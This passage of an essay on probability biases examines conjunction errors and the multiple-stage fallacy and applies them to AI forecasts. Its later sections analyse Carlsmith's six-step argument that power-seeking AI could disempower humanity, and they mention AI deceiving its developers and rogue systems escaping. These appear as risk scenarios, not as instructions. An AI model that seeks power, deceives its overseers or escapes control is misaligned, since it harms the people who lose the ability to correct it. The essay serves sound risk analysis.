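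Averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Of these students, 48% thought he was more likely to both run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging can't produce that answer, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that go into it. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations and that all of these strategies lead to overestimates.

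### Cases that people forget, and cases that a writer spells out

In the flood example, a specific cause reminded people of a way for the flood to happen. Tversky and Koehler developed this idea into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. A person weighs the support for a claim, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, against the support for the alternative:

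judged probability = support for the claim ÷ (support for the claim + support for the alternative)

"Unpacking" a claim means listing particular cases of it. This raises the claim's support, because the list includes cases that the general description did not bring to mind. Suppose that for some reader, "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 8. The reader's probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. If a writer then lists three kinds of catastrophe, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the total support rises to 3.5 and the probability rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the writer had instead listed ways to avoid a catastrophe, raising the support for the alternative from 8 to 12, the probability would have fallen to 2/14, or about 14%.

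Karmarkar (2022) reviews evidence for the effect. For example, people think a patient is more likely to survive when they see a list of ways the patient could survive. Unlike the conjunction fallacy, this change isn't necessarily a mistake. If a reader had never thought of one of the three catastrophes, 30% may be the better estimate. But if the writer lists cases on only one side, the reader's estimate moves in that direction regardless of the truth.

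People are also bad at noticing what a list omits. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault trees* (1978), using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the figures. The full diagram had six branches for specific causes, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh called "all other problems". A group of 93 students who saw it put 7.8% of failures in the seventh branch. Another 29 students saw a diagram without three of the specific branches, to which the first group had assigned 39% of failures. The second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there and gave most of the missing share to the causes still shown.

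Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did little better. Those who saw the shortened diagram put 22% under "all other problems", while the answers of those who saw the full diagram implied 44%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Splitting a branch in two made it seem more important, but adding detail to the whole diagram had only small effects. So how a writer divides up the possibilities can matter more than how much detail the writer gives.

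One possible remedy is to imagine more futures. Scenario consultants help businesses construct several full stories about the future and identify what would drive each one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this exercise on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The book is better known for its finding that "foxes", who are open-minded and self-critical, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. LeCompte notes in a review of the same title that the hedgehogs also predicted too much change.

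In the scenario exercises, which concerned the futures of Canada and Japan, experts judged each possibility more probable as they worked through more possibilities in more detail. As a result, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The foxes were more susceptible to this than the hedgehogs because they were more willing to find merit in each new story. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing about the exercises in *Mind Wide Open*, calls this a fascinating exception to the book's main finding.

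Support theory explains how the total can get so high. Suppose there are four possible futures, each with a support of 1 when someone describes it. An expert judging the first should weigh it against a combined support of 3 for the others. But if the expert thinks of the others only as "anything else", their combined support may be only 2. The expert then gives the first future a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Judging each of the others the same way brings the total to 133%. Making the four numbers add up to 100% removes the contradiction, but it cannot correct for a fifth future that nobody thought of.

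### Is the fallacy a misunderstanding?

Some psychologists think the experiments mostly show that people interpret the wording differently from how the experimenters intended. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and a more detailed story may well be more plausible. People also expect a question to be sensible, so someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might assume that the first means a bank teller who is not a feminist.

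Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated much of this. They had 119 students rate each statement about Linda on a scale, which gave the students no reason to read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Even so, 82% rated the combination higher. Tversky and Kahneman also ran an experiment without using the word "probable". Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but whenever it comes up, the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

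Gerd Gigerenzer, the most persistent critic of this research, argues that such errors largely disappear when the question is about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but less with the effort to knock down the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves discovered that frequencies help. Their error rates varied greatly with the form of the question:

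| Question | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which statement is more probable? | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda: which statement would you bet $10 on? | 60 students | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement | 64 graduate students with training in statistics | 36% |
| Heart attacks: what *percentage* of the men surveyed? | 147 students | 65% |
| Heart attacks: *how many* of 100 men? | 117 students | 25% |
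| The same, after estimating how many are over 55 | 360 students | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought the drop occurred because counting individual men makes it obvious that one group lies inside the other. Their critics think it occurred because "how many" is a clearer question than "how probable". Either way, the practical advice for a forecaster is to imagine 100 futures and count the ones in which the scenario happens.

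Later studies have confirmed that the fallacy exists, but how often people commit it varies. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, describe it as a reliable finding across at least 40 years of research, with rates of 80% or more for some events and very low rates for others. They argue that people reason according to probability theory but with random noise, which can lead them to rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda experiment with a small reward for the right answer, and far fewer people made the error. Even fewer made it when they could discuss the problem in groups of three.

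These results count against treating the 85% as a fact about human judgement in general. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point, and noted that they had designed their problems to produce errors. The reward and the discussion probably work best when people can recognise the right answer once somebody points it out, as in the Linda problem. They seem less likely to have helped the forecasters in Istanbul, who each saw only one statement and had nothing to compare it with.

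### Language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked language models for the probabilities of related events and checked the answers against the rules of probability. The answers often broke the rules, and in ways that resembled human errors.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured such contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that model weights are stolen, but a 30% chance that the theft happens and a Chinese superhuman coder follows. A trader could buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the theft happens, and sell it a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if both events happen. If both happen, the payments cancel out and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If only the theft happens, the trader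 gains another dollar. Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer such contradictions tended to forecast more accurately.

Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Anyone who uses a current model to judge a scenario can test the model by asking for the probability of the whole story and the probability of just its ending in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the first answer becomes part of the model's input, which can make the second answer agree with it.

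### Reading an AI scenario, and writing one

Judging by these experiments, many readers of a story like AI 2027 will overestimate the probability of the exact story. Its events explain one another, its characters behave as readers would expect, and each step seems likely once the previous one has happened. Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario raised the forecasters' average estimate by a factor of more than three, but that figure comes from two very improbable events, so it can't be used as a general correction.

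The effect of a detailed story on a reader's probability for its ending is harder to assess. Slovic and colleagues describe how biologists who raised hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s soon regretted it, because public discussion made the dangers seem more real without any new evidence. They also cite research on people living on flood plains, who could not imagine a flood worse than those they remembered and so prepared too little. A vivid story about AI could make its ending seem more likely without evidence, or it could help readers take seriously a outcome they had underestimated because they could not imagine it. Readers who write down a probability for the ending before they start can at least see how much the story changed their estimate, and ask which of its arguments justified the change.

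Readers can also check which futures a scenario leaves out. AI 2027 has two endings, but both follow from the same first ten steps, so a reader who divides 100% between them has left out every future in which AI progress stalls or the theft never happens. A fair comparison would describe some of those futures in as much detail. Sceptics need this check too, because a well-told story in which the AI boom collapses gains credibility in the same way.

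People who write a scenario are probably more prone to these errors than its readers, because they have spent months on one chain of causes. The AI 2027 team took steps that should help, such as discarding drafts, running exercises with other people and writing a second ending. But Tetlock's results suggest that working out more futures can lead people to assign each one too high a probability, unless they make the probabilities add up to 100%.

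Training can reduce some of these errors. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave forecasters in a four-year tournament less than an hour of training against common biases, which improved their accuracy scores by 6 to 11%. Nilsson and colleagues found that people overestimated conjunctions less when they could see the probabilities of the separate events. That favours writing down a probability for each step of a scenario, although doing so can also lead to a joint probability that is too low.

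## Can splitting a claim into many steps make it look too unlikely?

In a March 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He had previously called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people often commit it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy.

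His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting American elections. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

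By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers then gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

Trump's win does not show that 2% was unreasonable, since events given a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in August might have been sensible. He objected to the 25% and identified three errors that can produce such a number.

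### Not updating enough on the earlier steps

The chain rule requires the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead judged Trump's chances of collecting delegates in spring 2016 by how strong a candidate he seemed in August 2015. But if Trump had survived months of scrutiny and done well in the early contests, he was probably a stronger candidate than he had seemed.

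To see how much this can matter, suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as in Silver's list, but his chance of passing all six is 11%. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 72%.

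Forecasters can know the rule and still get this wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Forecasters may also base all their estimates on a single theory. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* describes how commitment to "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders largely determine the nominee, made it hard for analysts to accept what the polls showed. Anyone who relied on that theory would have given Trump a low chance at every stage, and each stage he passed should have made them doubt the theory.

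Aron T's *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats this as the main reason that multiplying the steps' probabilities tends to give low answers. Aron T adds that people often estimate a chain because they disagree with someone who thinks it likely. If the first three steps then happen, they have evidence that the other person's view of the world is better than theirs, even if they don't understand why. Similarly, a trader who has lost money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing.

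This applies only to steps the two people disagreed about. If a sceptic and an enthusiast both expected AI companies to build larger datacentres, the new datacentres are no reason to trust the enthusiast about superintelligence.

### Ignoring other routes

Multiplying the steps gives the probability that the outcome happens by the listed route. Yudkowsky thought that other routes had not mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital points out that Trump never needed the sixth stage, because he collected enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a fight at the convention.

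The effect could have been large. Suppose a candidate who survives the first four stages has a 50% chance of collecting enough delegates and, if he falls short, a 50% chance of winning a fight at the convention. His chance of the nomination is then 50% + 50% × 50% = 75%, not the 25% we get by requiring him to do both. That is close to the market price, even without any updating. People betting in March also had information missing from Silver's list, such as how weak Trump's rivals had turned out to be. So his example illustrates the faults well, but we can't tell from it which of them made the forecast too low.

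A forecaster can correct for other routes by imagining that the outcome has happened and asking how likely it is that all the listed steps happened too. If the last step is the outcome itself, then:

P(outcome) = P(all the steps) ÷ P(all the steps, given the outcome)

Suppose the steps have a joint probability of 2%. If the outcome, when it happens, follows those steps 80% of the time, its probability is 2.5%. If it follows them only 10% of the time, its probability is 20%. Aron T thinks critics exaggerate the problem of omitted routes, because in serious arguments about AI takeover, most of the listed conditions would probably have to hold for one to happen. That seems right for a short list of broad conditions, but a story with dates and named actors may describe only a small share of the ways to reach its ending.

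### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

People tend to choose middling probabilities for each step, so splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower the joint probability they calculate. The table shows the joint probability when every step has the same probability given the earlier ones.

| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
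| 85% | 44% | 20% | 4% |

Saying 85% when the right figure is 95% is a modest error, but repeated over ten steps it gives an overall probability of about 20% instead of 60%. A sceptic who wants a lower number can get one by adding steps, even if the audience chooses the probabilities.

Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially vulnerable, because they had learned to distrust figures such as 90%. The market price for Trump implied about a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention, and he wrote that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without the market. Caution at each step can also produce great confidence about the whole, since a forecaster who gives each of thirty steps 85% is more than 99% sure that the chain will fail.

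### Is it really a fallacy?

The chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication cannot be the mistake. Defenders of the method have joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the theorem is false. All three faults that Yudkowsky describes lie in the forecaster's inputs or in how the forecaster interprets the result. If the conditional probabilities are right and the steps are necessary, the answer is right for any number of steps.

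His other example led to a dispute about this. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company could freeze people after death and someone could later revive them. Kaufman split the process into many steps and got a low answer. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and accused him of the first two faults.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, his probability of the cryonics company going out of business was conditional on society not having collapsed first. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them much less likely than the main one, in which someone scans the brain and runs it on a computer. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He also denied looking for reasons to be sceptical,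 saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman seems to have answered the charge that he multiplied the wrong kind of probability. It is less clear whether he raised his estimates for later steps enough when he assumed the earlier ones had succeeded. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance to the freezing and storage going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to adjust fully for a surprise one has only imagined, and called this a reason to take predictions made by this method less seriously.

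He still thought the method was better than the alternative. Businesses use it to estimate what share of the people who see an offer will buy, by estimating how many continue from each step to the next. He said these estimates do much better than a single guess at the total. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Both examples are encouraging, but nobody can directly measure the conditional probabilities for the steps to superintelligence, as a business can by counting how many customers reach each step.

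Yudkowsky advised against ever reasoning this way, but a single guess can hide how much has to go right. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an outcome that needs six steps is committed to an average of about 82% for each step, given the earlier ones. They may find that reasonable, but they can't examine it until they have listed the steps. As Kaufman noted, splitting a plan into steps also helps against the planning fallacy, because it makes people think about what could delay them.

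Other commenters worried that people would use the label "fallacy" to dismiss any low estimate that has several steps without finding a fault in it. The evidence that the method usually gives answers that are too low is also thin. Yudkowsky's post had two examples, and the outcome of one is still unknown. Critics tend to remember a low estimate for something that then happened and forget the many for things that did not. Aron T was 75% confident that the method is biased downwards, but had not found good data to show it. A fair test would need a large set of step-by-step forecasts, scored against what happened and compared with single guesses about the same events.

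Someone replying to Aron T's post argued that even a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six steps, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the others, so the chance of building a correct model is only 8%. This argument itself makes a claim look too unlikely by splitting it into six steps and multiplying, which shows how easy the mistake is to make. It also wrongly assumes that a correct model can't underestimate any step, when an estimate that is too low at one step can cancel out one that is too high at another.

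### The same error in arguments for catastrophe

The reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make a disjunctive claim look too likely. Suppose there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one happening is just under 10%. If a reader finds 1% too extreme and gives each way 5% instead, that chance rises to about 40%. People seldom write out this calculation. More often they say that AI could cause a disaster in many ways, and their listeners imagine a high overall probability.

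An argument that many things must go right for AI to be safe has the same weakness. Suppose a pessimist lists two dozen things that will change once AI systems become more powerful than people, and says that a safety method must cope with every one. If we give the method a 95% chance of coping with each change, its chance of working comes out at 29%. But if its true chance were 90%, the figures would have to average 99.6%, and few people would dare to give figures that high.

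Someone could have argued in the same way that AI would never make attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right all at once. Image generators learned to do all of these, partly because the same training improved several skills together. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because developers had years to correct the early systems' mistakes, and those mistakes were harmless. In the pessimist's scenario, the first failure could be fatal. To settle the matter, the two sides would need to ask whether a single cause could make the method cope with most of the changes, or fail at most of them.

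### Dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion were already arguing about a similar calculation. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Alvin Plantinga (2000) asked whether historical evidence alone could justify belief in the central claims of Christianity. He divided the case into six steps and gave each a probability he considered generous, assuming the earlier steps were true.

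| Step | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 90% |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 90–100% |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 70–90% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 60–80% |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 90% |
| That extension of his teachings is true | 70–90% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 21%, and using the middle of each range gives about 35%. Plantinga called this the "principle of dwindling probabilities". He was a Christian, and concluded that faith must have a source other than historical argument.

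Plantinga was more careful than many people who multiply the probabilities of a forecast's steps. His numbers were conditional, he thought it "ludicrous" to treat them as exact, and he said their product was only a lower limit, because the central claims could be true even if some of the steps were false. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), he wrote that such arguments show at most that Christian belief is "not wholly improbable", which describes how much the arguments prove and does not mean that Christian belief has a probability of 35%.

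Plantinga's main target, the philosopher Richard Swinburne, thought Plantinga still gave too little weight to the other routes. Swinburne's *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* also argues that the probability of a long chain need not fall much. Suppose an inspector randomly samples 90 widgets from a batch of 100 and finds that all of them are red. Swinburne put the chance that the whole batch is red at about 90%. Each of the ten remaining widgets is a step in the chain, so the steps must average about 99%. A standard calculation gives the same result. If every possible number of red widgets was equally likely beforehand, the next widget has a 91/92 chance of being red, the one after that 92/93, and so on up to 100/101. The product is 91/101, or about 90%.

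Craig's *problem of dwindling probabilities* gives a scientific example. Astronomers' belief that Cygnus X-1 is a black hole depends on about six assumptions, including general relativity and an estimate of its mass. If each assumption were 90% likely, the joint probability would be only 53%, yet most astronomers are confident of the conclusion. The simplest explanation is that several of these assumptions are more than 90% likely, given the others.

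Timothy McGrew raised a different objection in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004), and he and Lydia McGrew returned to it in *A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection of Jesus* (2009). They argued that Plantinga had used a probability for God's existence that left out the evidence for the resurrection, and had then treated it as a limit on what that evidence could establish. In their example, you have never heard of Alvin Plantinga in the morning, and think it unlikely that a philosopher of that name teaches at Notre Dame. In the evening you get an email from him. He can't have written to you unless he exists, so at any one time his existence must be at least as probable as his having written. But the email raises both probabilities, so the evening probability that he wrote to you can be higher than the morning probability that he exists.

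In a 2006 answer that the McGrews quote, Plantinga still insisted that one must settle the probability of God's existence first. The McGrews are right about the arithmetic, whatever one thinks of the evidence for the resurrection. A later step cannot be more probable than an earlier one that it requires, but evidence for the later step can make both more probable.

Their point only partly applies to forecasts. A forecaster has no testimony from 2030, so can't confirm the end of a chain and reason backwards as a historian can. On the evidence available today, a chain is still no more likely than its least likely step. But some of today's evidence may bear directly on a late step. For instance, an experiment in which an AI deceives its developers is evidence about misalignment whether or not China has stolen model weights. New evidence also keeps arriving, so a joint probability calculated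 in April 2025 is not an upper limit on the right figure for December 2026. Swinburne's and Plantinga's points about other routes apply to forecasts unchanged.

### Four tests for a list of steps

To test whether a step is necessary, a reader can imagine that the outcome has happened and try to explain how it came about without that step. If this is easy, the list should include another route or leave the step out. Whether a step is necessary depends on the outcome being forecast. The exact story of AI 2027 requires a theft of model weights, but an American company could build a superintelligence without one.

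The probability given to each step should assume that all the earlier steps happened. Before estimating it, it helps to write down the most likely reason they did. In Silver's case, this might have been that Republican voters cared much less about the party's leaders than he had thought. If the reason doesn't change any later estimate, either the steps are unrelated or the forecaster hasn't taken the earlier successes seriously enough. Assuming the earlier steps happened can also lower a later estimate, as when rapid progress in AI provokes strict laws.

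A forecaster's estimates should give the same total whether a chain is treated as six steps or as two groups of three, because the chain rule makes the two equivalent. Six steps at 50% each imply a 12.5% chance for each half of the chain, given everything before it, and about 1.6% for the whole. If the forecaster considers each half afresh and says 40%, the total is 16%, about ten times higher. At least one set of estimates must then be wrong, but not necessarily the six-step set, because people also overestimate chains that they don't split.

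Splitting the complement, the claim that the outcome will not happen, can make it look too unlikely as well. Suppose a forecaster's steps give a 5% chance that AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2030. For that not to happen, today's methods must fall short, researchers must fail to find better ones in time, and AI's own help with the research must fail to close the gap. If the forecaster gives each of these conditions a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the complement gets about 22%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 27%. The forecaster has to raise some of the estimates, and should look first at those they chose mainly because a higher number would have sounded too sure.

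## What do step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe say, and why do they differ?

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the danger from AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It has six steps and gives about a 5% chance that by 2070 humanity will have permanently lost power to AI systems it could not control. Other people have since put their own numbers into the same steps, and their answers range from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

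### Six steps to losing control

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, makes an argument about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or political strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

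| Step | Probability | Main reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised programs might do the same work |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | Training might remove most of the tendency, and tests might catch the rest |
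| 4. Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents might already have prompted a response |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | The world might get its act together after the first disasters |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Here, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so people might survive one. The six figures multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for existential catastrophes that don't fit the steps.

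He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and warned readers of all three of its faults. He also had doubts because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and because most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

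As a check, Carlsmith rebuilt the argument with three steps: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these gives 4.6%, close to his six-step estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make his numbers consistent. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the steps.

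### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he gave the steps in the three-step version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then made an off-the-cuff estimate for the six-step version and got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that splitting the claim into more steps had lowered even his own estimate.

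Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined the 5%. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The 5% lies between them. But Carlsmith's own three-step estimate was 4.6%, well below 12.5%. If this habit had produced his numbers, the three-step estimate should have been higher than the longer one, unless he adjusted it to match, which he partly did.

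Soares also objected to how the argument was structured. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as a conjunction of six events, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails to happen. One could just as well treat survival as the conjunction. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that is competent and takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his real estimates, but he wanted to show that a cautious person can use Carlsmith's method and reach a much higher probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith did.

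Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive even if not all three conditions held. This is the omitted-routes objection applied to a pessimistic estimate. If the three together guaranteed survival, and humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, its total chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 20%, or 38%.

Soares expected some catastrophes to come by routes that don't meet all six conditions, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith thought that steps 4 to 6 are part of nearly any story in which AI takes over, and doubted that these routes accounted for more than half of the risk. If they accounted for exactly half, his total would double to about 10%. So they cannot explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, which comes mainly from disagreement about the steps themselves.

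Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most sharply about what would happen after a first disaster. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so the world would probably get no warning. If it did get one, he expected the world to waste it, as he thought it was wasting the warning from Covid-19. Carlsmith thought that an AI that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. But he partly accepted Soares's argument that there would be no warning, and was considering a higher figure for step 5 because AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to do far worse. Raising only that step from 40% to 80% would bring his total to about 10%.

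### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put Carlsmith's questions to a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reported their median forecasts.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
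| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Overall estimate | about 5%, later over 10% | 1% | over 77% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap, but so could the use of medians, because a product of medians can differ from what most of the group believes. Suppose three people judge a chain of two steps. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, yet two of the three people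 think the chain has a 9% chance.

Step 6, whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to permanently take power from humanity, is partly a question of values, so a record of predicting elections or wars is weak evidence that the superforecasters' 40% is right. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Carlsmith moved his view only somewhat towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to them on questions about events decades away, where their track record is less proven.

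Other reviewers differed far more. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the spread among their estimates at about six orders of magnitude, although they all used the same framework. The lowest estimate, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave step 3 a 0.1% chance and step 5 a 0.5% chance. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% raises Thorstad's estimate to 0.7%, so those two judgements account for a factor of 32,000. Anyone deciding whose estimate is closer to the truth can examine those two steps before the other four.

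### Bentham's Bulldog's five ways to be safe

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% chance of human extinction or disempowerment through misaligned AI. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, set out the five steps behind this estimate in a reply, after checking with the blogger what each one meant.

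| What might save us, if nothing earlier has | Chance that it does | Chance that the danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| No one ever builds AI able to seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes nearly all such AI safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods and companies use them | 70% | 30% |
| The AI gives itself away, and the world bans it until it is safe | 60% | 40% |
| Even a hostile AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

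The probabilities in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog thought this made a misaligned superintelligence more likely than a car accident to kill his readers, and he urged some of them to take up safety research.

He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that his numbers were explicitly conditional on the failure of everything earlier in the list, and that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. He contrasted his case with Silver's forecast about Trump. A candidate who has survived the first rounds will probably survive the rest, he argued, but if companies build misaligned AI and nobody gets a warning, it is still far from certain that everyone dies.

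Harms replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. The third step assumes that ordinary training has already failed, yet the blogger's reasons for optimism about it included using reinforcement learning to steer the AI's drives. Reinforcement learning is a large part of ordinary training, so the blogger had counted the same evidence twice. Harms suggested combining the second and third steps into one, which would need a 91% chance of success to give the same answer.

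The suggestion is a good test of Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. His two 70% answers together imply a 91% chance that people will make such AI safe, but he might not have said 91% if he had been asked only once. If he had said 70%, his total would be 8.6% instead of 2.6%. An answer of 91% is defensible, but it requires more confidence than either 70% answer seemed to.

Harms also objected to the blogger's habit of judging each step by "the outside view", meaning a general sense that controversial claims are uncertain. To show what can go wrong, he split the next hundred years into single years, each of which humanity must survive alongside superintelligence. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might feel that a 99% chance of survival is a modest estimate for that year. But using 99% for every year gives a 37% chance of surviving all hundred, and so a 63% chance of doom.

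This is the multiple-stage fallacy producing a pessimistic estimate, and the calculation ignores what people would learn by surviving. If they had lived alongside superintelligence for 66 years, they would probably have learned how to do so safely. If the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of doom over the century is about 18%.

Harms also complained that the list leaves out whole kinds of disaster. An AI might obey a person who wants to do something terrible, one rogue system might escape among thousands of safe ones, or people might gradually give up control to keep pace with competitors. Bentham's Bulldog did estimate the first of these, misuse, at 8%. That is about three times the 2.6% he gave his whole chain, so the 2.6% leaves out most of the risk he sees.

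Harms offered no total of his own and dislikes arguing over such numbers. His reply gives good reasons to think 2.6% is too low by the blogger's own standards, but we can't determine from it whether the right figure is 9% or 90%.

### Ten steps to transformative AI
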